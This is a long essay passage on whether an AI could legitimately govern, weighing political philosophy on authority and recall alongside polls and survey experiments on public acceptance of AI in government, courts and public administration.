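The political philosopher Thomas Christiano bases the right to rule on public equality. As Rost summarises it, institutions must treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognise. An election does this crudely but visibly, because everyone knows that a billionaire has only one vote. A machine might weigh everyone's interests with perfect impartiality and still fail this test if citizens had no way to see that it did.

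The machine's designers could try to make the equality visible, perhaps by publishing code that collects every citizen's preferences and gives each the same weight. That would probably satisfy Christiano better than a black box would, but it would undermine the argument from Raz that the machine has a right to rule because it judges better than its subjects. A machine that only adds up their preferences is in effect counting votes, and Raz himself complained that votes track what people want and not whether they have good reason to want it.

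Courts and central banks don't give everyone an equal say either. They are compatible with public equality because an elected legislature creates them, sets their task and can change it. A machine could therefore make rules without violating public equality, as long as people with an equal vote have authority over it.

### Rules that nobody can follow

The philosopher John Danaher modelled his 2016 argument about "the threat of algocracy" on Estlund's objection to rule by experts. He argued that legitimate public decisions have to come from procedures people can take part in and understand. As algorithms take over more of the work, citizens lose the ability to do either, even if the decisions get better. Danaher considered two remedies, resisting the algorithms and accommodating them by helping people keep up, but doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

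Danaher's complaint has two parts, and transparency would fix only one. Rost separates them by drawing on John Rawls, who required that citizens be able to understand the reasons for a law, and Jürgen Habermas, who required that the law come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. A machine that explained every rule in plain language might pass Rawls's test, but it would fail Habermas's if nobody had discussed the rules before they took effect.

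*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) sets out a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out that whoever governs them does so legitimately and with proper authority. They need this whether or not any particular decision went against them. Without it, they can't tell whether the power over them respects their liberty, their equality and their right to govern themselves together.

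He traces the opacity of computer systems to secrecy, complexity and inscrutability. The owner of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to inform decisions about detention before trial, keeps its workings secret. A social media platform has so many interacting parts that no single person understands the whole. A machine-learning model may rest on billions of statistical relations that even its developers can't interpret. A law could end the secrecy, and careful documentation can make complex systems somewhat easier to understand. Inscrutability is harder to remedy, but it undermines publicity less than it seems to, because citizens can establish who authorised a system, for what purpose and within what limits without knowing how it produced each result.

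Publicity is only one of Lazar's demands. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he argues that governing by algorithm can be proper if it has justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is in the hands of those with the authority to do it. A superb machine meets the first condition and perhaps the second, but its excellence has no bearing on whether it has the authority to govern. If authority has to come from the community's power to govern itself, as Lazar's stress on self-determination suggests, a machine could hardly ever be a justified authority in its own right, though it could still exercise power on behalf of people who were.

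*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* similarly argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of perceived legitimacy. Engineers who align a system ask whether it pursues the right objectives, but the public also asks what right anyone had to set them.

### What defenders of machine rule can say

The most obvious reply is that human government is opaque too. Few taxpayers have read the tax code, and few voters could explain how their central bank sets interest rates. If opacity destroyed legitimacy, hardly any modern state would be legitimate. This reply is strong against the demand that every citizen understand every rule, but weaker against Lazar, because a voter who can't follow the central bank's models can still find out who appointed its governor.

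Rost adds that legislators can monitor a central bank because they and their advisers are roughly as clever as the bankers. He tests institutions on six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, correctability, freedom from domination, limited scope and resilience. Using existing expert bodies as the baseline, he finds that an imagined superintelligence with bounded powers has structural failures on four of them. Better design might fix its scope and resilience, but Rost thinks new political theory would be needed to deal with reasons too complex for citizens to grasp and a permanent gap in ability between them and the machine. Checks that once worked separately would also start to fail together, because each depends on people being able to see what the ruler is doing.

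Rost would reject a proposal that fails any one of the six tests, yet admits that existing expert bodies don't pass all six perfectly. Applied strictly, the standard would rule out some central banks. It also gives little reason to reject narrower machines. Software that sets speed limits is not more intelligent overall than a traffic department, and the department can check its work.

Another reply is that engineers and lawmakers can supply the explanations. Where nobody can explain each decision, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes publishing stable principles that state what a system is for and what it will not do, and sending short letters giving reasons when a decision has serious consequences. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, goes further and proposes that the public write the principles. Anthropic, a private company, already trains its models on a written "constitution",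 but the company chose the contents. Abiri wants the public to draft a constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and developers would have to use it for every leading model in the country.

That would help with authorisation, and it would let people debate the values behind the machine's rules. Abiri accepts that individual decisions would often be impossible to understand, and assumes for the sake of argument that training on a constitution works as its developers claim. A principle such as "treat road users fairly" also leaves almost every decision to the machine, including how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to prevent one broken leg.

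Henrik Skaug Sætra offered a more direct defence of AI technocracy in 2020, which he called "shallow". He considered objections about participation, the amorality of machines, transparency and accountability, and concluded that none defeats the idea, provided that people choose society's basic goals and keep mechanisms for control and backup. He thought machines might even improve participation by freeing people to argue about goals. His argument is weakest where it separates goals from means. Even if a country sets the goal "reduce poverty without harming growth", every tax rate the machine then picks favours some people over others.

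Sætra also concedes a good deal to the critics by setting these conditions, because a machine that works towards goals people chose, under controls people operate, is closer to a very powerful civil service than to a sovereign.

### A referendum hands over the rules

Suppose a country votes by 58% to 42% to let an AI set its speed limits and tax rates, with no further vote in parliament. In one version, the voters can take the power back at any time by holding another referendum, while in the other the transfer is permanent.

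On Raz's theory the vote hardly matters. Kirby explains that for Raz, consent cannot normally justify an authority that fails the service conception, though it can make the difference for one that narrowly fails. If the AI does help people act on their reasons, it had authority over them as soon as it was in force, even if a general installed it. If it doesn't help them, even a 99% vote would not normally give it authority. A right of recall makes no difference either, except perhaps as a way to remove a machine that has stopped qualifying. Critics say that Raz overlooks a special bond between a government and its people, and this case is a very clear example of their objection.

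Himma gives consent a larger role, but on his account the referendum does not automatically give everyone a duty to obey. If a person's duty rested on her consent alone, she could end it whenever she liked, and the machine's rules would bind her no more than advice. Consent binds people when they give it together, each giving something up because they rely on the others to do the same. The 42% gave no such consent. If they have a duty to obey, it comes from whatever obliges a losing minority to accept any fair vote.

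Public equality is a plausible candidate, and it distinguishes the two versions. With a right of recall, people who voted against the machine keep an equal say in whether it goes on ruling and can campaign to end its rule. Under the permanent transfer, everyone loses that say for good, including those who voted yes. Twenty years later, nobody under 38 will have voted on the machine. The voters of a single day will have decided for every later electorate, which is hard to describe as treating later voters as equals.

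The republican philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the permanent version even if every rule turned out well. He defines people as free only if no one has the *capacity* to interfere with them arbitrarily, so people under a kind master are still unfree. Of the theories Rost surveys, fiduciary theory, which compares the state to a trustee, is the most favorable to AI government because it does not require people to have chosen their trustee. But it does require that they be able to revoke the arrangement.

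One argument for making the AI's rule permanent is that people can have good reasons to limit their own future choices, as when they entrench rights in a constitution or stop politicians from setting interest rates. If voters could recall the AI right after any unpopular tax rise, it would soon have to set popular taxes, and the country would lose the better judgement it had voted for. But this is a reason to make recall slow, not to ban it. The constitution could require two votes a year apart, or a larger majority. Most entrenched constitutions allow amendment, and legislatures that make a central bank independent can usually change its mandate.

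The AI could have real authority, much as a regulator does, if its remit were limited and there were a workable way to recall it. Drivers and taxpayers would have a duty to follow its rules because a body entitled to delegate the job had given it to the AI. A good record would be a reason for voters to keep it on. The AI would still have no right to rule in its own name, but it would lose nothing without one.

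A recall clause doesn't guarantee that voters could remove the AI in practice. Rost argues that shutting the system down must be technically possible, and that identifiable human institutions must have both the power and the ability to do it. Each of these conditions can erode. Voters would need figures on the AI's performance from an independent source. They would also need a set of rules to fall back on immediately, since a country can't go long without a tax code. And they would face steady pressure to widen the AI's remit, because a machine that sets better speed limits will probably set better parking charges, and then perhaps better planning rules. If the country also didn't replace its tax experts as they retired, voters might win a recall and have nobody who could write the next budget.

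## How many people say they would accept rule by machine?

Pollsters have asked about ideas similar to handing a country's laws to an AI since at least 2019, though no country has held a referendum on it. Published figures for support run from under 4% to 58%. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that the results of AI opinion surveys depend heavily on framing, sample and timing. On this topic, support among the same people can differ by more than thirty points depending on how the question is framed.

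In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public opinion on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for its ninth Global Dialogue. Of these, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them when asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

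These answers are compatible, because people can think a machine would judge better than a politician and still not want it in charge. Estlund draws this distinction between an expert and a boss. Few respondents wanted a human to make community decisions for them either (8.4%), while nearly half (49.7%) wanted an AI to help them understand the issues and then to decide for themselves. Of the 12% or so who wanted to hand the decision over, about three in ten chose the AI, which is not far below 36.6%. Much of the drop to 3.7% therefore seems to come from reluctance to hand over decisions at all. "Community decisions" also suggests something that residents could settle at a meeting. If the project had asked about the national tax code, more people might have wanted a human or a machine to decide for them.

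The 65.8% is harder to dismiss, because the project asked people to assume roughly what the argument from Raz requires, that the machine would get more decisions right, and they still refused. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one explanation, that humans should make the decision because it affects them and does not affect the AI. The other 34% is closer to an upper limit on support for machine rule-making than an estimate of it, because it may include people who avoided the word "never" but would allow machine rule-making only in an emergency or only with a human veto.

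None of these percentages describes the world's population. The project recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants were unusually urban and comfortable online, and 67% were under 35. The project calls the exercise a structured dialogue rather than a nationally representative poll, though it described its 2025 rounds as using "a representative sample of the globe".

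### Where the 58% comes from

Two Collective Intelligence Project reports covering 2025 differ on what the highest figure, 58%, measures. In *Democracy and AI*, it is the share of participants who agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. If correct, that would show a majority for something close to rule by machine. In *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% is the figure for trust in chatbots, and 37% agreed when asked directly whether AI could make better decisions.

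The second version is almost certainly right. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, in May 2025, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 38% thought AI could make better decisions than government representatives. The project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* also gives 38% for three pooled rounds with about 3,000 participants in total. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, written after the sixth round, says this result had held steady every time, which rules out a round at 58%. The mix-up may have started with pages such as *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which puts a paragraph about better decisions under a heading about trusting chatbots more than representatives.

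In the project's fourth round, 58% of people trusted their chatbot and 28% trusted elected officials. The project reports this as 58% trusting chatbots more than elected representatives, but some people presumably trusted both. The share who trusted the chatbot and did not trust officials could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 58%.

Trusting a chatbot is also very different from wanting it to govern. Users can ignore a chatbot's explanation of a rash or its draft of a letter, but an elected official can raise their taxes. Commentators have still used trust in chatbots as evidence about support for machine rule. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) cited the gap between 58% and 28% and called it "no longer just theoretical", because Albania had appointed Diella.

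### Better than politicians, or good enough?

An older poll shows how much answers can depend on what AI is compared with. In January 2019 IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 adults in seven European countries, and a quarter said they would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians (World Economic Forum, 2019). Yet 70% of those surveyed said that unchecked technological innovation could do more harm than good to society. They answered years before most people had used a chatbot, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

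Many people have a low opinion of politicians, so a respondent who prefers AI to politicians may have a low opinion of both. Across OECD countries, 40% of people believe that elected officials "do not care about people like me", according to the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government*.

The AI questions in the OECD's 2025 Trust Survey, which covered 33 countries, were about government agencies, not politicians. They asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how confident they were that agencies using AI would achieve each of six good outcomes, and the OECD counted answers of 6 or more as confident. On average, 35% of people were not confident of any of the outcomes, while 22% were confident of five or six (*Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard*, 2026).

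Respondents were most confident about results, with 43% expecting services better tailored to individual needs and 42% expecting lower costs. Only 35% expected fair and unbiased treatment, 34% expected the government to be open about where it uses AI, and 32% expected it to protect their personal information. People therefore give government AI more credit for output legitimacy than for throughput legitimacy, though the gap between tailored services and fair treatment is only eight points.

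The OECD labels the 35% "very skeptical", which overstates their hostility, because someone who answered 5, the neutral midpoint, to all six questions would be in that group. Up to a quarter of respondents gave a neutral answer or said they did not know when asked about individual outcomes. Many of them may have no view yet of what their government does with AI. The OECD's questions were also about agencies that use AI, which could mean a chatbot on a tax website. Someone might expect all six good outcomes from that and still be appalled by a machine legislature.

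### From paperwork to parliament

Support also depends on the machine's role. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked people in the United Kingdom and Japan how far they would support AI helping members of parliament (MPs) and AI replacing them as decision-makers. The same researchers reported answers about less political work in *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026). Both papers use online surveys from November 2024. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"), and these were the averages:

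| Use of AI | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Only one of the eight averages, for routine paperwork in Japan, is above the midpoint of 3. Support falls in both countries at every step towards political power. The decline is fairly even in Japan, but British support drops sharply at the last step, where nearly four in five respondents chose the lowest answer. The average and spread of the British answers imply that at most about 10% chose 4 or 5. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 30% for Japan.

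Ten percent is well below the quarter that IE University found, even though its seven countries included the UK. The results are five years apart and IE University's covers six other countries, so wording can't explain the whole difference. But IE University's respondents were comparing AI with politicians, whereas Pickering and colleagues let people reject the machine without expressing approval of their MP.

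Their wording is also ambiguous. "AI or robots" may have made some people imagine a humanoid robot in parliament, and the researchers point to earlier studies in which Japanese respondents were relatively comfortable with robots. "Taking decisions for politicians" could mean replacing politicians or only taking on some of their work. The averages also cover only people who gave an opinion on every question. Excluding those who answered "don't know" or skipped a question reduced the British sample from 1,322 to 990.

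In both countries, older people were less willing than younger people to let AI make politicians' decisions. Two-thirds of participants in the Global Dialogues were under 35, so the results probably overstate support for rule by machine.

Support nonetheless fell in a similar way in the ninth dialogue as the machine gained power. While 38.0% of participants said that people should use AI to find common ground "whenever it might be useful", only 13.5% would base new policy or rules on the common ground it found. On a question about applying rules, 33.0% preferred an AI that applied the existing ones and gave a quick answer to a longer meeting in person. That is about nine times the share who wanted an AI to decide for them, although some of the 33% may have chosen the AI to avoid the meeting.

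Participants often preferred a machine's help to a person's. On how to spend local taxes, 47.8% chose help from AI and 28.0% chose help from a human. Even on rules about online content, 40.9% chose AI and 22.2% chose a human. People who strongly oppose letting a machine make the rules may therefore be happy for one to brief them before they vote.

### When more is at stake

The machine's role does not fully explain people's objections. In the ninth dialogue, 70.6% of participants said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, slightly more than the 65.8% who said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Again, they were assuming that the AI was more accurate. A criminal sentence applies an existing rule to a particular case, so people who objected only to machines making rules should have minded it less.

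People object much less to using AI for welfare claims. In another OECD survey, from 2024, 40% of people thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure. These decisions also involve applying rules, and a wrong one can leave a family without money for rent. But the AI was only helping, and an agency can usually correct a refused claim more easily than a court can make up for a wrongful prison sentence.

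People seem to care a good deal about being able to undo a mistake. In the sixth Global Dialogue, around eight in ten said they want an AI that handles money or suggests medical treatment to ask permission before acting, even if that makes it slower. Of those who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made an error.

High stakes may also explain some of the opposition to machine rule-making. "The rules everyone lives under" brings to mind criminal law or a constitution more readily than a variable speed limit. A poll about software that resets a motorway's speed limit every hour might get answers closer to those about routine administration. If so, the 65.8% is a poor guide to how people would feel about a machine with a few narrow powers.

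### Are people just fed up with politicians?

The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that its results reflect human institutions more than AI. It thinks people are responding to whatever they find consistent and reliable, and not necessarily handing moral authority to machines. The ninth dialogue offers some support for this. Of those asked, 48.7% said one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything.

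Support for machine rule does not seem to come mostly from distrust of politicians. Pickering and colleagues found that trust in government in the UK had no measurable relationship with support for AI or robots making politicians' decisions, after they accounted for age, sex, education, ideology, trust in other people and willingness to take risks. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more willing to let AI decide, by about 0.05 on the five-point scale for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. The difference between complete distrust and complete trust would be only 0.3 points.

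In both countries, people who trusted their government more were also more supportive of AI in the lesser roles. The OECD likewise found that individuals who trust their government tend to be more positive about its use of AI. This is unsurprising, because someone who expects an agency to treat people badly will expect the same when it uses AI. But countries with more trusting populations are not reliably more optimistic about government AI.

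In a German survey by the political scientist König, populists appeared to oppose AI in political decision-making, although they might be expected to welcome any chance to be rid of the political class.

Distrust of politicians might not turn into support for rule by machine, because somebody still has to build the machine, choose its goals and pay for it. A voter who thinks politicians look after themselves may expect them to choose an AI that favours politicians. Handing the job to a technology company would not reassure many people either. In the 2025 dialogues, 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

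The British results don't rule out a weaker version of the theory. Right-leaning respondents were more supportive of AI both helping and replacing politicians, and the survey took place four months after a Labour government came to power. Some of them may have been thinking of the particular politicians AI would replace. Pickering and colleagues suggest instead that British conservatives associate AI with economic growth, but they call this speculation. In Japan, ideology made no significant difference.

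Feelings about AI predict support better than feelings about government do, and people who like AI are more willing to be governed by it. Adding whether people thought AI was beneficial, found it frightening and knew how it could help them to the analysis raised the share of variation explained in support for replacing politicians from 5% to 13% in the UK and from 7% to 12% in Japan. Most of the variation remains unexplained. British graduates were more supportive than other people of AI that helps MPs, but once the analysis accounted for attitudes to AI, they were less supportive of AI that replaces MPs.

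Distrust could still have inflated the 36.6% who think AI would make better decisions than their representatives, since people can rate a machine above their MP because they rate their MP very low. But the surveys give little reason to think that a low opinion of MPs makes people want a machine in charge. If a leader proposed replacing an unpopular parliament with an AI, many of the voters angriest with parliament might also oppose the AI.

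## Do people judge a machine's decision as less fair than a human's?

People usually judge a decision as less fair when a machine makes it alone, but the difference is often small, and it mostly disappears when a person keeps the final say. The evidence comes from experiments, because polls can't separate opinions of the machine from opinions of everything else people associate with it. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should never make the rules may be imagining bad rules, a robot in parliament or a technology company in charge.

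A vignette experiment avoids this problem by giving people a short description of a decision and changing only who made it. Suppose 1,000 people read about a driver caught at 41 in a 30 zone. Half of them, picked at random, read that a council clerk issued the fine, and the other half read that software did. Everyone then rates the fairness of the fine from 1 to 7. Because the split is random, the two groups should have much the same views on speeding, councils and computers. If the clerk's fine averages 5.0 and the software's 4.5, the half-point gap is the effect of the decision-maker.

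The comparison works only if the two descriptions are otherwise alike. If the clerk's version also mentions that the driver had a chance to explain herself, that chance may account for some of the gap. Several of the experiments below have a similar problem.

Survey experiments are still a small part of the research on public attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12.4% on survey experiments.

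### The same budget from politicians and from a machine

The experiment closest to machine rule-making appears in Starke and Lünich's *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*. In April 2019, 572 volunteers from a German research panel read about 250 words on how the European Union divides up its annual budget. Everyone saw the same division in a pie chart, and only the last paragraph of the text varied. It said that EU politicians had decided alone, that an AI system had decided alone, or that politicians had passed a budget suggested by AI.

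Participants rated the decision on five-point scales that correspond to input, throughput and output legitimacy. AI alone scored 0.49 points lower than politicians alone on whether people like them had a say, and the mixed arrangement scored 0.26 lower. AI alone also scored 0.35 lower on whether the process was fair and appropriate, while the mixed arrangement did as well as the politicians. Participants were 0.35 points less willing to accept the budget when AI alone had set it. These effects are small by the usual standards, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.25.

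The machine's low score for having a say is partly accurate, since people don't vote for software. But the politicians scored only 1.9 out of 5 on the same question, so the machine did worse than an arrangement that people already felt gave them little say.

Participants also thought the budget was less likely to achieve its goals, such as better transport links and a cleaner environment, when AI alone had drawn it up than when politicians had (3.15 against 3.37). Their expectations depended partly on who made the decision, even though the same money would build the same railways. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that good results will win people over to rule by machine. But participants were only predicting the results, and seeing train services improve over ten years might have changed their minds.

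In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, the same researchers and a colleague (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) tested a more concrete case, asking 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version a citizens' council picked suitable areas, and in the other an AI system did, using technical data and information about local acceptance. A regional authority made the final decision in both. Respondents rated the AI version 0.23 points lower on having a say. Their ratings of the two versions did not differ detectably on fairness, expected results or willingness to accept the decision.

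This comparison offers only tentative support for AI that advises officials, because it has two weaknesses. German planners don't routinely use citizens' councils, so the human version gave residents more of a say than they would normally get. Lünich and colleagues accept that the council may explain the gap. Participants also barely noticed the difference in technology. They rated its role in the decision at about 3.6 out of 5 in the AI version and 3.2 in the human one. In the EU experiment, the corresponding ratings were 4.2 for the mixed arrangement and 2.1 for politicians alone. The small difference may partly explain the lack of a fairness gap.

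Half of the participants also read a quotation from Germany's economics minister that described energy as a weapon, to test whether people would tolerate unusual methods in an emergency. The quotation made no measurable difference, perhaps because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already made energy a security issue for everybody.

### Accuracy counts for more than a human touch

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between two options that differ in many features. Because the features vary independently, researchers can work out how much each one affects an option's chance of being chosen, averaged over the others. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) used this method with 2,143 UK residents in December 2019. Participants compared pairs of systems for deciding on work visas and residents' parking permits. The algorithm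 made anywhere from 25% to 100% of the decision, and an official made the rest.

For visas, giving the official 75% of the decision instead of none of it raised a system's chance of being chosen by 4 percentage points. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% added 18 points. Removing the right to appeal lowered the chance by 9 points, increasing the cost of each application from £10 to £1,000 lowered it by 20, and keeping the workings of the algorithm secret lowered it by only 3. When participants rated the systems for fairness instead of choosing between them, human involvement made hardly any difference.

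Horvath and colleagues found little sign that people were more forgiving of an inaccurate or opaque algorithm when an official did more of the work, although they had expected this.

People therefore seem to care more about whether the system is accurate, and whether they can challenge its decisions, than about how much of the work a person does. However, every option used AI, so participants could not choose a fully human process. They also learned how accurate the algorithm was but not how accurate the officials were, and knowing the officials' accuracy might have made them want more or less human involvement.

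### A day in robot court

Courts are a harder test for machines because people expect a judge to listen. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which Americans read about a human or an AI judge deciding a consumer dispute, a bail application or a criminal sentence. The descriptions also varied in whether the person got a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that a human could understand how the judge reached it.

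Participants considered the human judge's proceedings fairer. But a hearing made both kinds of judge seem fairer, so people did not think speaking to a machine was meaningless. An interpretable decision also helped narrow the gap. In some comparisons, an AI judge who offered these things seemed as fair as a human judge who didn't. Explanations seem to help outside the courtroom too. Henning and Langenbach found in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

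A machine has to offer more than a human does to be judged equally fair. If a human judge already holds a hearing, a robot judge that also holds one is still seen as less fair, though the gap would be wider without it. The finding matters most where people now get very little from humans. Few drivers with a parking ticket speak to anyone about it, and software could give all of them a hearing at little cost.

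In an exploratory analysis by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, the fairness gap seemed to come more from doubts about whether the AI judge would be accurate and thorough than from a feeling that it could not understand the person in front of it. Tyler's theory of procedural justice instead suggests that people would miss being heard and understood by another person. If doubts about accuracy do drive the gap, evidence that machines apply the law correctly, like GPT-5's perfect score in Posner and Saran's test, might narrow it. But Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured these beliefs without varying them, so the doubts may not have caused the gap. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might call it inaccurate to justify the dislike.

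*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up to the robot court study, and three of its five researchers worked on both. Its 7,651 participants judged similar cases, and some read about a human judge who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. This arrangement eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the judge barely scrutinized the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

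That result should worry anyone who wants real oversight, because a court could let an algorithm decide nearly everything, have a judge glance at each file, and lose little public respect. The researchers call this risk "human-washing".

### Better service and less control

Efficiency is the main argument for using AI in government, and a British experiment suggests that it increases trust but has a drawback. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) start from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when people delegate a task and can't fully watch how it is done. They expect three problems when the task is delegated to an AI system. Officials and citizens may be unable to understand its decisions (assessability), take the task back from it (dependency) or challenge its decisions (contestability). Dependency could defeat the recall clause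 in a referendum on rule by machine.

The researchers recruited 1,201 people through Prolific and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three descriptions, one about tax returns, one about welfare claims and one about bail. For each, chance determined which of five versions they saw. In one, humans did the work. In another, AI did it and brought clear benefits, such as faster refunds. The other three repeated the benefits and added a paragraph about one of the three problems. After each description, participants rated how far they trusted the government and how far they felt that control over important decisions was slipping away. These were the averages on seven-point scales:

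| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI that the state can no longer do without | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI whose decisions are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI that nobody can see into | 2.66 | 5.43 |

In the second row, people trusted the government more when AI sped things up, but also felt that they had less control. A pre-test with 301 other people may help explain why. Those who had read only about the benefits were already more likely to agree that the government could no longer function without AI, although their text didn't mention redundancies or loss of expertise. They may have inferred that an office that sends every file through a machine will come to depend on it.

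The rise in trust should be interpreted cautiously because the human version described flawed services. Tax officials made mistakes because the work was tedious, welfare claims took four to six weeks, and tired judges treated similar defendants differently. The AI versions described machines that fixed these faults. The experiment therefore does not show that people would trust a machine more than an office that already worked well.

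The texts about risks are just as slanted in the opposite direction. In the tax version on contestability, officials are "a mere rubber stamp for what the machine proposes" and the system has become a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". In the version on dependency, errors have already occurred and nobody left in the office could find the cause. Unsurprisingly, between 66% and 71% of answers after such texts called for less AI. A text about human officials losing files and ignoring appeals might have damaged trust about as much, but the experiment didn't include one.

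The results also varied across the three policy areas in ways the overall averages don't show. For welfare, the falls in trust after the texts on dependency and contestability were too small to rule out chance, and the rise in the sense of lost control after the text on benefits was just short of significance. Trust rose most for welfare, by 0.67 points, compared with about 0.4 for tax and bail. People may be more willing to tolerate a machine's faults where the human service leaves families waiting for money.

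Wuttke and colleagues predict "failure by success", in which AI works well, governments use more of it, and people then discover the problems and withdraw their trust. Their experiment supports the claim that people react badly when they learn of the problems. It does not show whether people would ever pay attention to how a fast, reliable tax machine works, and few pay attention to how the tax office works now.

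The results also seem to conflict with the follow-up on robot judges, where even a judge who barely looked at the recommendation was enough to close the gap. In this study, people who learned that officials approved nearly everything without checking trusted the government less than if there had been no AI at all. This may be because people who read only that a judge made the final decision can assume the judge would have caught a mistake, while people who read that officials don't check can't. If so, human-washing stops working once people learn how little the officials check.

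### An eight-minute job for an algorithm

All these participants judged decisions that affected other people, or nobody. Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University tested whether people's views change when the decisions affect them personally. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises their three-round experiment, which 1,502 American online workers completed.

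In February 2023 the workers answered questions about using predictive algorithms instead of people for public decisions, including where to send police patrols, who should get parole and how to allocate food stamps. The researchers then offered them one of two eight-minute jobs. One paid $1, and the other paid $3 and supposedly suited people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. Three days later the workers learned which job they had got. Some were told that an algorithm had chosen, and others that a named member of staff had. The researchers had randomly assigned both the job and the decision-maker each worker was told about. Unknown to the workers, both jobs involved the same work.

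Four to seven days after the job, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers about public policy again. Having had an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to their views, and neither did whether the algorithm had given them the better job or turned them down.

The workers had noticed whether the algorithm or "Danielle", the member of staff, was in charge. Those under the algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work. When rejected workers could comment, some objected that an algorithm could not know them personally, and others made much the same complaint about Danielle.

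The job itself contained a second experiment. Workers read eight expert comments and rated their tone. Some workers read comments that were mostly favourable to AI, some read mostly critical ones, and the rest read comments about fashion. The comments about AI changed workers' opinions, whereas working for an algorithm had not. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who read critical comments were 8 points less likely to. Workers who were initially sceptical moved in favour of AI after reading about its benefits, so people were not just accepting the comments that matched their existing beliefs.

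King's College London overstates the effect of new information by calling it "a major catalyst for changing minds". The shift across all the policy areas combined was small, and views on parole and restraining orders hardly moved. But the effect lasted for days, while Wuttke and colleagues measured theirs straight after people finished reading.

The two experiments also differ on whether favourable or unfavourable information has more effect. Favourable comments had the larger effect on the American workers, but in Britain a paragraph about risks more than cancelled out a paragraph about benefits. The wording could explain this, because the American workers read experts' opinions about what AI might do, while the British participants read about things that had already gone wrong in the tax office they were imagining.

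The null result for experience may not extend to more serious encounters with algorithms. Losing a $2 bonus to an algorithm is a minor annoyance, and people may see no link between it and how the state should grant parole. Years of dealing with an automated tax or benefits office could change their views. Still, the experiment is evidence against the hope that people will accept AI in government simply because they are used to algorithms elsewhere.

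### Why machines score lower

People tend to call a process fair when they like the result, whoever makes the decision. In the wind-turbine experiment, each extra point of enthusiasm for wind power went with a fairness rating almost half a point higher, while whether the procedure used the AI or the citizens' council made almost no difference. But this can't explain why machines score lower, because people in the EU experiment still rated the machine lower when everyone saw the same budget.

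Distrust of human decision-makers seems to make people more favorable to a machine only when they have a specific reason to think it will do better. British participants preferred AI to slow and error-prone offices. But Starke and Lünich's participants rated EU politicians very low on listening to people, and rated the machine even lower. In the wind-turbine experiment, people who trusted politicians more thought both arrangements were more legitimate, including the one with AI. Similarly, in the polls, distrust of politicians did not turn into support for rule by machine.

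High stakes matter too, but not in every case. Before they did any work for an algorithm, the American workers objected most to AI in decisions that punish people, and were more open to it for things like placing street lights. But British trust in government rose almost as much when AI improved bail decisions as when it improved tax returns, although a bail decision can put someone in jail. The AI in the bail description only produced an initial risk assessment. Biały and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the wider research, with people more supportive when AI adds to what humans can do, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten people's rights.

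In the parking permit experiment, people did not want humans involved more when the decision required more judgement. In one version, permits depended on where people lived, which left officials little discretion. In another, they depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a great deal. With wide discretion, a system that gave officials most of the decision was no more popular than one that left everything to the algorithm. Participants may have worried that officials would play favourites, though the experiment did not measure this.

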